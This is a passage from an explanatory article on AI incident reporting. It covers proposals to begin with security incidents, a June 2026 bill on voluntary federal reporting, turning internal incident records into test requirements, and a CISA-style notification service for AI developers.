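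McGregor wants governments to start with security incidents, because procedures for sharing information about software flaws already exist and companies object less. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and set out voluntary steps towards federal reporting. McGregor hopes to extend such systems to other harms later. Until then, there would be no reason to include a wrong drug instruction or a missed case of sepsis in a security database.

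He recommends that companies have their in-house lawyers turn internal incident records into engineering requirements. An engineer might then receive the instruction "test every release on overlapping speech" without a memo about the patient who bled. This could get more findings into a company's tests, but an outsider could not connect the test with the incident or check that it covered the right fault.

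Gailmard and colleagues also describe a system that both collects reports and delivers warnings. In 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency began a pilot programme to notify organisations of vulnerabilities in their systems. It has contacted more than 7,600 organisations, which led to the repair or containment of over three million vulnerabilities. A similar service for AI could notify a developer that several hospitals had reported the same fault in products built on its model. The service's operators would first need to know which model each product uses.
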